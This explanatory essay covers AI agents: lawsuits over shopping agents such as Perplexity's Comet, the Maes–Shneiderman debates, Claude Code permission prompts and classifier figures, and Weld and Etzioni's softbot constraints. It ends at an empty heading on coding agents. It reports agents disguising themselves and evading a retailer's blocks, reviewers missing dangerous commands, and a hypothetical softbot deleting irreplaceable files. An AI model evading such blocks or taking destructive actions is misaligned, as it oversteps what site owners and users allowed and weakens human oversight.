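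The law firm Severson & Werson reports on a later California case in which people accused others of copying computer files containing their private medical and legal information. The accusers had no claim for trespass to chattels because the files were undamaged and they could still use them. By that standard, a shopping agent's loading a few dozen pages from a modern retailer's servers is unlikely to count as trespass.

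### Perplexity, Cloudflare and Amazon

The argument returned with LLM agents. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, of disguising its crawlers to fetch pages from websites that had disallowed them. Perplexity replied that fetching a page because a user has asked a question is not crawling. This may be a good reason to think that rules written for crawlers do not apply, but it does not answer the charge of disguise. A company that believes it is entitled to fetch a page can do so under its own name, and the obvious reason not to is that the site might then refuse the request.

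Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns what happens inside customers' accounts, whereas the earlier quarrel was about published web pages. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional AI assistant. A user can tell the assistant to find a product on Amazon, and it uses the site through the user's account. The assistant relies partly on instructions from Perplexity's servers, which may receive screenshots of the browser.

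Before the Comet browser's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its agents would not be welcome. Perplexity then declined to have Comet announce in the User-agent field when the assistant was in control. Amazon has acknowledged that it would have used such an announcement to block the assistant. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it.

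Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, saying that a trespass was no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called the legal threats bullying, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports. Although Amazon used the word "trespass", it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart. The part of the federal act that Amazon used required it to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and thereby caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

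This route avoids the obstacle that *Hamidi* created for trespass claims. Amazon's evidence of loss included the many hours its employees had spent on tools to block Comet and detect its return, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*. A shop can therefore count the cost of keeping an agent out as harm the agent did, without showing that the agent slowed its servers.

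In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon's password-protected pages while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court held that users' consent did not entitle a company to keep using Facebook's computers after Facebook expressly told it to stop.

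The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August 2026. The three appeal judges found that it was the user who accessed Amazon's servers, and they did not decide whose permission counts. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets out their reasoning. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which the judges took to mean a person, and they regarded the assistant as a tool. Even if Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, that did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. The judges were also reluctant to read a criminal statute broadly, because on Amazon's reading its own customers might be committing a crime by using the assistant.

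They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They thought that if the assistant made shopping worse, customers would blame it, since they had chosen to use it. An injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the amended complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law. As of early December 2026, no later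 step has been reported and no court has decided the case on its merits.

The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit, and that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, and had refused a request to leave Amazon out. About three weeks later, Meta quietly began signing some of Muse's web requests.

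### Does the agent inherit its user's right to visit?

The Ninth Circuit's view of Comet is close to what Leane said about BargainFinder, and it makes good sense, because a shop does not get to approve its customers' browsers or the software that reads a page aloud to a blind customer.

But users cannot give an agent rights they do not have. Amazon maintains that its customers have agreed to conditions that exclude unauthorized agents. If those conditions are valid, a customer's right to use the site never included sending Comet. An agent also involves its maker in the visit, whereas a friend who shops from someone else's list does not normally send pictures of the visit to a company that hopes to take over part of the shop's business.

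The number of users matters too, as Koster had warned. One user's right to visit a website doesn't settle how the company behind a popular agent should manage its users' combined traffic, which only that company can do.

### Does the owner decide who comes in?

Judge Whyte thought eBay could turn away such an agent because the company's servers were private property. There is also a practical argument that a website's operator must be able to shut out an attacker at once, without first proving to a court that it is harmful.

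Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Comet less well, because a delivery app advertises restaurants' menus and collects orders from the public, while Comet's assistant works inside an account that the customer already has with Amazon. Using the assistant is more like sending someone to collect a meal, and restaurants do not usually ask who that person is.

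The owner may also refuse for reasons that have little to do with protecting the site. One of Amazon's objections to Muse is that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. This is a loss to Amazon, which designed those pages to sell things, but a customer who wants the cheapest phone charger may use an agent precisely to avoid them.

A website's power to turn away agents also affects competition between the companies that make them. Perplexity argued on appeal that the ban was meant to stifle competitors in AI, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Perplexity had an obvious interest in making that argument, but the concern is reasonable. If every large shop may choose which agents to admit, a company like Meta can probably negotiate access, while a small developer will find it much harder.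 eBay likewise licensed only a limited number of carefully chosen auction search sites. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Trade associations for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs.

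Requiring agents to identify themselves is a more modest and better rule than letting websites refuse them. It places almost no burden on the agent's maker, and it helps a shop investigate fraud or sort out a mistaken order. But shops use the information to shut agents out. BargainFinder reportedly obeyed robots.txt, and several shops blocked it. Bidder's Edge turned to proxies after eBay blocked its addresses, and Perplexity would not identify its assistant to a shop that had already promised to refuse it. A duty to identify agents will probably work only if shops' reasons for refusing them are limited to problems such as excessive load, fraud or a security risk. None of these courts has imposed such a limit, and doing so would probably take legislation.

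### What the courts have not settled

The August ruling depends a good deal on how Comet works, and the older agents worked differently.

| Agent | Where it ran | When it visited the shop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BargainFinder | Andersen's computers | When a user searched for a CD | Several shops blocked it; no lawsuit |
| Bidder's Edge | The company's computers, later through proxies | Repeatedly, to update a database | Injunction for eBay |
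| Comet's assistant | The user's computer, with instructions from Perplexity's servers | When a user gave it a task | Injunction for Amazon, cancelled on appeal |

A court could more easily find that a company is itself accessing the shop's servers if the company's own computers contact the shop, as Andersen's did, even when a customer has asked for every visit. The same might be true of ChatGPT-User, which uses OpenAI's servers to fetch pages. The Ninth Circuit did not rule this out. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and they expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, including for torts such as trespass.

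It is also unclear how much an agent's maker can do before the law treats the maker as the visitor. Eric Goldman, who teaches Internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, compares Perplexity with RMG, a company that Ticketmaster sued successfully in 2007. As he understands the facts, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce tickets, and relayed their requests through many network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. Or perhaps Amazon can still win against Perplexity on a different legal theory.

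The contract claim is also difficult, because the people who agreed to Amazon's conditions are its customers. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could presumably close the accounts of customers who use Comet, or even sue them, though few retailers would want to. To succeed against Perplexity, it would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted the terms or was responsible for customers breaking them. eBay had a similar problem in 2000, when the court was unsure whether Bidder's Edge had agreed to eBay's rules.

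Goldman worries that if such terms become easy to enforce, ordinary users could face serious legal trouble for not checking, before each visit, whether a website allows their software. He also finds it hard to explain why the law should ignore Amazon's wishes when Amazon has stated them clearly, and he does not expect an easy answer.

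## How much should a user hand over to an agent, and when is trust justified?

Even if every website admitted agents, users would still have to decide how much to leave to them. An agent saves little work if it asks permission for every step, but it can do a lot of damage before anybody notices if it never asks. Pattie Maes thought an agent should start by watching its user and get more freedom as the user saw it make good decisions.

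### Learning by watching the user

Maes thought that anyone building an assistant faced two problems, competence and trust, according to *Agents*, Brandeis University's lecture notes on her 1994 article. The agent has to know when and how to help, and the user has to feel comfortable leaving the task to it. The usual designs of the time had trouble with both. Users who wrote their own rules for sorting mail had to notice that a rule would help, express it in an abstract language and keep it up to date as their habits changed. Giving the agent a large store of expert knowledge instead took engineers an enormous amount of work, and users might not know how the agent worked or what its limits were.

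Maes's agents learned from the user. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, describe the method, which works as follows for mail:

1. Each time the user does something with a message, the agent stores the action together with a description of the message, such as its sender, the keywords in its subject line and whether the user has replied to it.
2. When a new message arrives, the agent calculates how different it is from each stored one. Features that have predicted the user's actions well count for more. If the user files mail by sender, for instance, a difference in sender matters a lot.
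3. The agent takes the closest few cases, say five, and predicts the action that they best support.
4. It calculates a confidence level for the prediction.
5. If the confidence is above a "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. If it is above a higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acts without asking and adds the action to a report that the user can read at any time.

The formula for the confidence is:

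```
confidence = (1 − (d1/n1) / (d2/n2)) × (n1 + n2) / N
```

N is the number of cases the agent considers. Among those similar enough to count, n1 is the number that support the predicted action, and d1 is the distance to the closest of them. n2 and d2 are the same measures for the cases where the user did something else. The first part of the formula is high when the supporting cases are closer and more numerous than the others. The second part lowers the agent's confidence when it has seen few similar messages.

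Suppose the user filed four of the five closest messages in one folder, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and deleted the fifth, at a distance of 0.6. The agent's confidence is 1 − (0.2/4)/(0.6/1), or about 0.92. A less experienced agent might find only two filed messages and one deleted message similar enough to count. With the same distances, its confidence would be 0.5. If the user had set the thresholds at 0.4 for suggesting and 0.8 for acting, the experienced agent would file the message and the inexperienced one would only suggest filing it.

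Users set the two thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they could demand more confidence before the agent did something that was hard to reverse. A confidence level of 0.92 does not mean that the agent is right 92% of the time. Maes and Kozierok therefore proposed showing users a graph of the agent's right and wrong predictions, with the confidence of each, to help them decide where to set the thresholds.

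They tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. The results are good evidence that the agents could learn. But the users were simulated, so the tests provide little evidence about whether people would come to trust the agents.

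The argument for gradual trust was partly psychological. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, recorded in Elon University's database of predictions, Maes said, "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time." She and Kozierok thought it would probably be a mistake to give people a sophisticated, autonomous agent from the start, because they would feel they had lost control. If the agent's abilities grew slowly, its user would have time to learn how it made decisions. The agent could also explain its decisions by showing earlier cases in which the user had done the same thing.

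This works only for tasks that people repeat. A user who has watched an agent file 300 messages has good reason to let it file the next one, but very little reason to let it book a holiday. Maes and Kozierok acknowledged that their agents could learn nothing where the user's behaviour followed no pattern. LLM agents can attempt a task that their user has never done before, but then the agent has no record of how the user does it, and the user has no record of how well the agent does it.

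### Shneiderman's case for staying in control

Maes and Kozierok credited their warning about loss of control to Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. Shneiderman did not think gradual learning solved the problem. He had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people act on visible objects, for instance by dragging a file into a folder. Each step is quick and reversible, and its effect appears immediately.

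Shneiderman thought that agents gave up most of the advantages of direct manipulation. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he doubted that a computer could easily work out what people intended, or that vague instructions were usually effective. He also argued that a program that adapts to its user does harm even if it surprises them only occasionally, because the user has to stop to see what has happened, may not know how to restore the previous state, and starts to worry about the next surprise. Asking the user first would help, but he noted that the questions "may still disrupt problem-solving processes and annoy users".

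Shneiderman's other main concern was responsibility. If people choose each action and can see what it does, they can accept responsibility for the result. He complained that advocates of agents usually avoided the subject and that their designs rarely let anybody monitor what an agent was doing. That was a little unfair to Maes, whose agents kept a report of everything they had done on their own.

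Shneiderman wanted better tools for automating repetitive work, in which users would record or specify exactly what the computer should repeat. To keep the risk low, users would need to be able to halt a job, resume it and undo unexpected damage.

### The debates of 1997

Maes and Shneiderman debated at conferences in January and March 1997. Their written statements for the March debate, in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), show a stark disagreement. Maes wrote that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation" if untrained people were to use computers effectively. Shneiderman replied that most users wanted interfaces they could understand, predict and control.

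Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less in person, and each concedes points to the other in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), a published set of excerpts. Shneiderman showed a program that displayed about 1,500 films as coloured dots, which a user could filter with sliders. Maes liked it, but thought that people sometimes want to be couch potatoes and have a film suggested to them. She compared agents to car mechanics. She would not repair her car's engine herself even if it had a perfect interface for doing so, and she did not mind giving up control of the details if the mechanic did a reasonable job.

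A user can let an agent handle the details and still keep control of the decision. Maes's group built a marketplace called Kasbah, where a user might tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD within two months, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9. The agent then haggled within those limits.

Maes conceded that agents were no substitute for a good interface, and that users must be able to understand and bypass them. She also agreed that the most successful agents so far had been almost invisible, without a cartoon face. Shneiderman offered "half a point" in return. He accepted that adaptive methods could be useful below the surface, as when a car's engine adjusts to the temperature, as long as the controls still behaved predictably.

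When somebody in the audience asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes answered that she worked on problems where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build an agent that was always right. Shneiderman answered that people in an emergency can do only what they have rehearsed, and that they switch off automatic systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. Each was right about the cases they had in mind. Maes noted that Shneiderman mostly studied professionals working with well-organised data, while she studied untrained people trying to cope with the Web.

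Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents, but did not see why this was a special problem for agents and not for software in general. Shneiderman responded with an example involving his own autofocus camera, which Maes had called a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat had used it to photograph them while they were speaking, and most of the pictures were blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the stage. Shneiderman thought he was partly to blame for not explaining the camera, and that perhaps so were Wexelblat, as its user, and the manufacturer, for a design that gave too little feedback. A blurred photograph is also the kind of minor mistake that Maes was willing to accept.

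Both sides made assumptions about how people delegate to each other. Maes relied on the comparison with a human assistant, whereas Shneiderman thought human relationships were a poor model for software. In the same year Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis, in *Delegating to Software Agents*, drew on research into delegation between people. Even with a human assistant, a manager has to explain the task, judge whether the assistant can do it and check the result, and may decide it is easier to do the job alone. Maes accepted some of this, observing in another 1995 remark, recorded by Elon University, that a task handed to anyone else, whether a person or a program, will be done a little less accurately.

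### When should an agent act without asking?

Two years after the debates, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, proposed a way to combine automation with direct control. Its example was LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something because of it. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If it went ahead, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct before saving.

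Horvitz's rule compares the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *G* the gain from performing a wanted action, and *L* the loss from performing an unwanted one. Compared with doing nothing, acting is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive only if

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

Horvitz assigned a separate value to each of four outcomes (the agent acts or doesn't, and the user wants the action or doesn't). The shorter formula follows from his equations if *G* and *L* are the differences between those values.

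If an unwanted action costs 20 and a wanted one gains 5, the threshold is 20/25, or 0.8. The units do not matter, because only the ratio of loss to gain affects the result. The threshold changes a great deal if the user can easily undo the action, or cannot undo it at all:

| Unwanted action | Loss | Gain | The agent should act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a calendar that the user can close | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |
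| Sends a message that needs an apology | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Deletes the only copy of a file | 495 | 5 | 0.99 |

An undo command can therefore be more useful than a smarter agent. Suppose a backup reduces the loss from a wrong deletion from 495 to 20. An agent that is right 85% of the time can then reasonably go ahead, whereas without the backup it would need to be right more than 99% of the time.

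Horvitz also considered asking the user. Asking is usually worse than doing what the user wants, because it interrupts them, but better than doing something they don't want. The agent therefore has two thresholds, as in Maes's design, but here they are calculated from the gains and losses. Suppose that an interruption counts as a loss of 1 and that the user always answers correctly. If the right action gains 5 and the wrong one loses 20, the agent should do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.95, and act when it is higher. For the deletion without a backup, the threshold for acting rises to 0.998.

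Horvitz thought carefully about how disruptive interruptions are. He found that people wanted more time to read longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user ignored a question, LookOut gave up after a while. When it could not work out which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. Users could also specify how disruptive they found interruptions, or set the thresholds themselves.

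The weak point in any such rule is the assumption that the user will read the question.

### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started with a much cruder policy. By default it asked before it ran a command or changed a file, so running a harmless test prompted the same sort of question as deleting a directory. Anthropic acknowledged in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this causes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could also turn off all the prompts with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" option. On 24 March 2026 the company introduced a safer alternative in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, Claude makes the permission decisions itself, and safeguards check its actions before they run.

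Users approve nearly all permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an early Anthropic figure of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97% in August 2026. These figures don't prove that nobody is reading the prompts, though people often cite them as proof. If 97 out of 100 commands are fine, a very careful person will approve 97. The important measure is how many of the bad commands people stop.

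Anthropic tested this too, and the human reviewers did poorly. According to the software blog Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier, an automatic check that decides which commands to block, stopped 937 of them (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

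Anthropic benefits commercially if people let its agent run for longer, and testers may be less careful than people whose own files are at risk. Both are reasons for caution, but neither easily explains why the same kind of reviewer did so much worse after 50 prompts.

These numbers undermine the case for asking in Horvitz's framework. Take the example with a gain of 5, a loss of 20 and an interruption that costs 1, and suppose that *p* is 0.8. With a perfectly attentive user, asking is worth 3, while acting and doing nothing are both worth 0. If the user approves every wanted action but stops only 13.6% of the unwanted ones, asking is worth about −0.5. In fact there is then no value of *p* at which asking is the best choice. The agent should do nothing below 0.8 and act above it, and the question only wastes time. (A dangerous command isn't quite the same as an unwanted one, so this is an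 illustration and not a measurement.)

Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is sensible, but the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Horvitz's question was also broader, because a command that rewrites good code may be safe and still not be what the user wanted.

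People seem to oversee agents better when they have something more substantial to judge. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and the Hyrax blog reports that users reject 39% of these plans, inferring that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. That is probably right, although a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one simply to ask for changes.

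Agents that use a web browser raise the same question about purchases and messages. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was designed to ask before it placed an order or sent an e-mail. Approving one order at the end of a shopping task is more like approving a plan than approving the fiftieth command of the afternoon, so people may well read the request more carefully. The tests on programmers can't show whether they do, and a shopper who gets such requests several times a day might also stop reading them.

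### Does trust grow with experience?

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, offers some support for Maes. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve its own actions about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions or more.

The same users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes how people stop approving each step and instead interrupt when something looks unusual. This is a reasonable way to work, similar to how an experienced manager treats a competent employee. However, the interruption rate may also be higher because experienced users give the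 agent harder tasks, where it makes more mistakes.

The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations. Anthropic pointed out, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that users had to change a setting to avoid approving every action. Some may have wanted the agent to act more independently all along and taken a while to change the setting. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using the agent long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the data.

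Supervising an agent by interrupting it also requires somebody to be watching. A turn is a stretch of work the agent does without new input from the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, so users mostly learn what the agent did in these turns after it has finished.

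### Whose prediction was right?

Shneiderman wrongly expected people to avoid complex programs whose behaviour they could not predict. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it. But he was right that an agent's questions would disrupt and annoy people, and his demands for monitoring and reversible steps look better now than they did in 1997, when the agents under discussion mostly sorted mail. He later moved some way towards automation, arguing in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that good designs can combine high levels of human control and automation.

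Maes was right that people would delegate and that they would give an agent more freedom over time. The evidence that this trust is justified is much weaker. In her design, trust applied to a particular kind of action, and users could check it against the agent's record. Someone who turns on automatic approval for everything because the agent has written good code has not learned whether it is careful with deletions. Maes seems to share this concern. *Wired* interviewed her again about agents for *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* (Rogers). She was still optimistic about them but called some of the engineers who build them "extremely naive" about how people interact with computers. She also thought misplaced confidence led users to trust answers when they shouldn't.

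Donald Norman's prediction best fits the evidence. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, he wrote that people might at first want to know about everything an agent did, but would find complete reports annoying once they trusted it. He was too optimistic on one point, because he expected attention to fall as reliability and comfort increased. In Anthropic's test, attention fell within a single session, after about 50 prompts, too soon for anyone to have learned much about whether the agent deserved trust.

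An agent should therefore rarely ask the user questions, and mainly about things a person can judge, such as a plan, a payment or an irreversible deletion. Automatic checks can handle most of the rest, as long as the user can see what the agent did and undo it. But this only helps if the agent, or a constraint built into it, can recognise an irreversible action before the agent takes it.

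## How can an agent be kept from doing harm while it follows an order?

The researchers who built the University of Washington's softbot worried that it might do exactly what a user asked and still cause damage. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined telling a softbot to bring a computer's disk use below 90%. The softbot succeeds, but it deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of scientific papers) without copying them to tape. They also imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

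The softbot's planner offered no protection against this. It guaranteed only that a plan would achieve its goal, so a plan to free disk space could include deleting somebody's papers. Weld and Etzioni borrowed their remedy from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots must obey people except where an order would injure a human being. They wanted agents to rank avoiding harm above obedience, and thought that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. Their paper offers a partial solution and calls on others to work on the problem.

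### Two kinds of standing instruction

In that solution, the user gives the agent constraints that apply to every order. A *dont-disturb* constraint forbids the agent from causing any new violation of a condition at any point, even if the user orders it to. A *restore* constraint lets the agent violate a condition while it works but requires it to undo the violation afterwards, unless the order requires otherwise.

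Let W0 be the state of the world when the agent receives the order, Wj the state after its j-th action, and Wn the state after its last. C is the condition and G is the goal the user has set. Slightly simplified, the definitions are:

```
dont-disturb(C): if C is true in W0, then C is true in every Wj
restore(C):      if C is true in W0, then C is true in Wn,
                 or G itself requires C to be false
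```

Both apply separately to each file or other object that the condition covers.

Under a dont-disturb constraint, the agent is responsible only for changes it makes itself. For example, if nobody else should be able to read a user's files, but one is already readable when the order arrives, the agent does not have to fix it. So dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. If the constraints instead required conditions to be true, no general procedure could tell whether a set of them was consistent.

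The dont-disturb constraint takes priority over an order and the restore constraint does not, because they protect against different kinds of harm. Weld and Etzioni reserved dont-disturb for conditions so hazardous that an agent should never cause them. Someone who asks for more disk space may not realize that they would lose a paper, so if there is no other way to free the space, the softbot should decline. Restore covers mess, such as a file that the agent has uncompressed and not compressed again. An agent that refused to work whenever it might leave something untidy would be useless.

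A drawback of this ranking is that a user who wants to throw away a paper without keeping a copy has to change the constraint before giving the order.

### Deleting paper.tex

Suppose the softbot is considering whether to delete a file called paper.tex, which is not on tape. Its user has given it this constraint:

```
dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file) )
```

In other words, the softbot must not cause any file *f* to be missing from both the tape and the disk. Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would break it. Deleting paper.tex means that paper.tex is no longer a file, which breaks the constraint if there is no copy on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

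| Response | When the planner can use it | For paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | No, because paper.tex exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can prevent | No, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | The planner can make another part of the constraint true | Yes, by copying paper.tex to tape first |
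| Refuse | Always | Yes, by leaving paper.tex alone |

Disavowing would work for a command to delete a file that does not exist. Confronting would work for a command that moves a file and overwrites any file with the same name at its destination, because the planner could first make sure no such file was there. Neither works for paper.tex, so the softbot must either archive the file or leave it where it is.

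Evasion works because the constraint then holds after every step:

| Step | On disk? | On tape? | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | No | Holds |
| Copy to tape | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Delete from disk | No | Yes | Holds |
| *Delete without copying* | No | No | Broken |

An agent can refuse an action and still carry out the order. If the softbot has no tape drive, the planner drops the deletion and looks for another way to free space, perhaps by compressing old mail. The order fails only if the planner finds no safe plan. Weld and Etzioni admitted that the search might take much longer, or never end, if some actions were ruled out.

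The check requires little computation. The number of comparisons is at most the number of the action's effects times the number of parts in the constraint, which is two for paper.tex. Weld and Etzioni chose this method partly because the alternatives were slow. An agent could assign a value to every outcome, as Horvitz later did for single decisions, but it might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Using a list of constraints is faster, but it gives a shopping list the same protection as a thesis, and the agent cannot weigh the loss of either against the benefit of finishing the job.

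The planner applies restore constraints only after it has found a safe way to carry out the order. It then adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan would leave out of place. To find an old message, for instance, the softbot uncompresses the mail files, searches them and compresses them again. If it cannot achieve one of the clean-up goals, it skips it and tries the next. Because the planner ignores tidiness when it chooses how to do the job, it may make a mess that nobody can clean up, even when a cleaner method was available. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in practice, and thought this was because most software commands are easy to reverse.

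### Thrift and vigilance

Nwana copied four softbot rules into his list of ethical issues: safety, tidiness, thrift and vigilance. Thrift and vigilance proved harder to program than the other two.

Thrift concerns resources that an agent has to use up. "To make an omelet, you have to break some eggs", Weld and Etzioni wrote. They suggested marking a valuable resource so that the agent would use as little of it as possible. But the agent might have to compare every possible plan to know which one used the least.

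A vigilant agent also stops its user from causing harm. Weld and Etzioni pointed out that computers already did this in a primitive way, with prompts like "Do you *really* want to delete all your files?" They also considered letting each constraint specify the people it applied to, so that an agent could clean up after one user or after everyone.

They expected users to find this extremely annoying. The agent does not know what Sam is trying to do, so it might undo something he did on purpose. It also does not know when he has finished, so it might tidy up while he is still working. If it could not fully observe its world, it might even neglect its orders and spend all its time looking for accidents to prevent. Programmers' response to constant permission prompts suggests that the prediction about annoyance was right, although those prompts concern the agent's actions, not the user's.

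### What the planner had to know

Weld and Etzioni explicitly assumed that the agent had complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changed the world while it worked, and that each action was a single, indivisible step with fully predictable effects. These conditions rarely hold on a computer that several people share.

Two softbots that obey the same constraint can still cause harm if they act at the same time. One might see that paper.tex is on tape and plan to delete it from the disk, while the other sees that it is on the disk and plans to reuse the tape. Each plan is safe on its own, but if both softbots go ahead, the paper is lost.

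Somebody also has to list the harms in advance. The constraint about tape does not stop the softbot from overwriting paper.tex with an empty file. This frees almost as much space as deleting it, and it satisfies the constraint because paper.tex is still a file. The softbot could also delete the final version if an early draft were on tape. A user can close each loophole with a better constraint, but has to think of the loophole first.

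Weld and Etzioni asked whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm, and wrote that their work raised more questions than it answered.

### Clarke on Asimov's laws

Roger Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, had just reached a more pessimistic conclusion about rules for robots. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article completed in January 1994, Clarke (1993) treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments and asked whether engineers could use the laws in real machines.

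Many of the difficulties Asimov found with his laws of robotics were about interpretation. In one story, somebody tells a robot to pull a control bar towards it "firmly", and the robot, which is much stronger than a person, bends the bar and ruins the mechanism. In another, a robot that can read minds tells people what they want to hear, because the truth would hurt them. The laws also require judgment. One robot knocks the breath out of a child when it snatches her from the path of a tractor, and she would have died if it had refused to cause even minor harm.

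Rules can also conflict, or fail because the robot does not know enough. In the story that introduced the laws, a robot circles a danger at the distance where an order to approach and the urge to protect itself balance. In a later story, one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another, unaware of this, serves it to someone, who dies.

Clarke tried to repair Asimov's laws of robotics by adding laws that the stories seemed to assume, including one against helping to build a robot that was not subject to the laws. He expected the longer, more complicated list to create new problems. He concluded that nobody could reliably constrain robots with a set of rules.

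This is too strong a conclusion to draw from fiction. As Clarke acknowledged, Asimov needed laws ambiguous enough to produce plots, so the stories illustrate how rules can fail but not how often they would. Weld and Etzioni's constraints avoid at least two of the problems. The planner does not have to interpret words like "harm", and it does not get stuck between constraints because it can always do nothing. But the person who writes the constraint must still resolve the ambiguity, as the empty paper.tex illustrates. Weld and Etzioni also left out most of the second half of Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. The poisoned milk is the same problem as the two softbots and the tape.

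Clarke's practical advice has aged better. He wanted engineers to plan for failure with backups and ways to recover, and to add a second set of controls to check that the first was working.

### Coding agents that deleted the wrong thing

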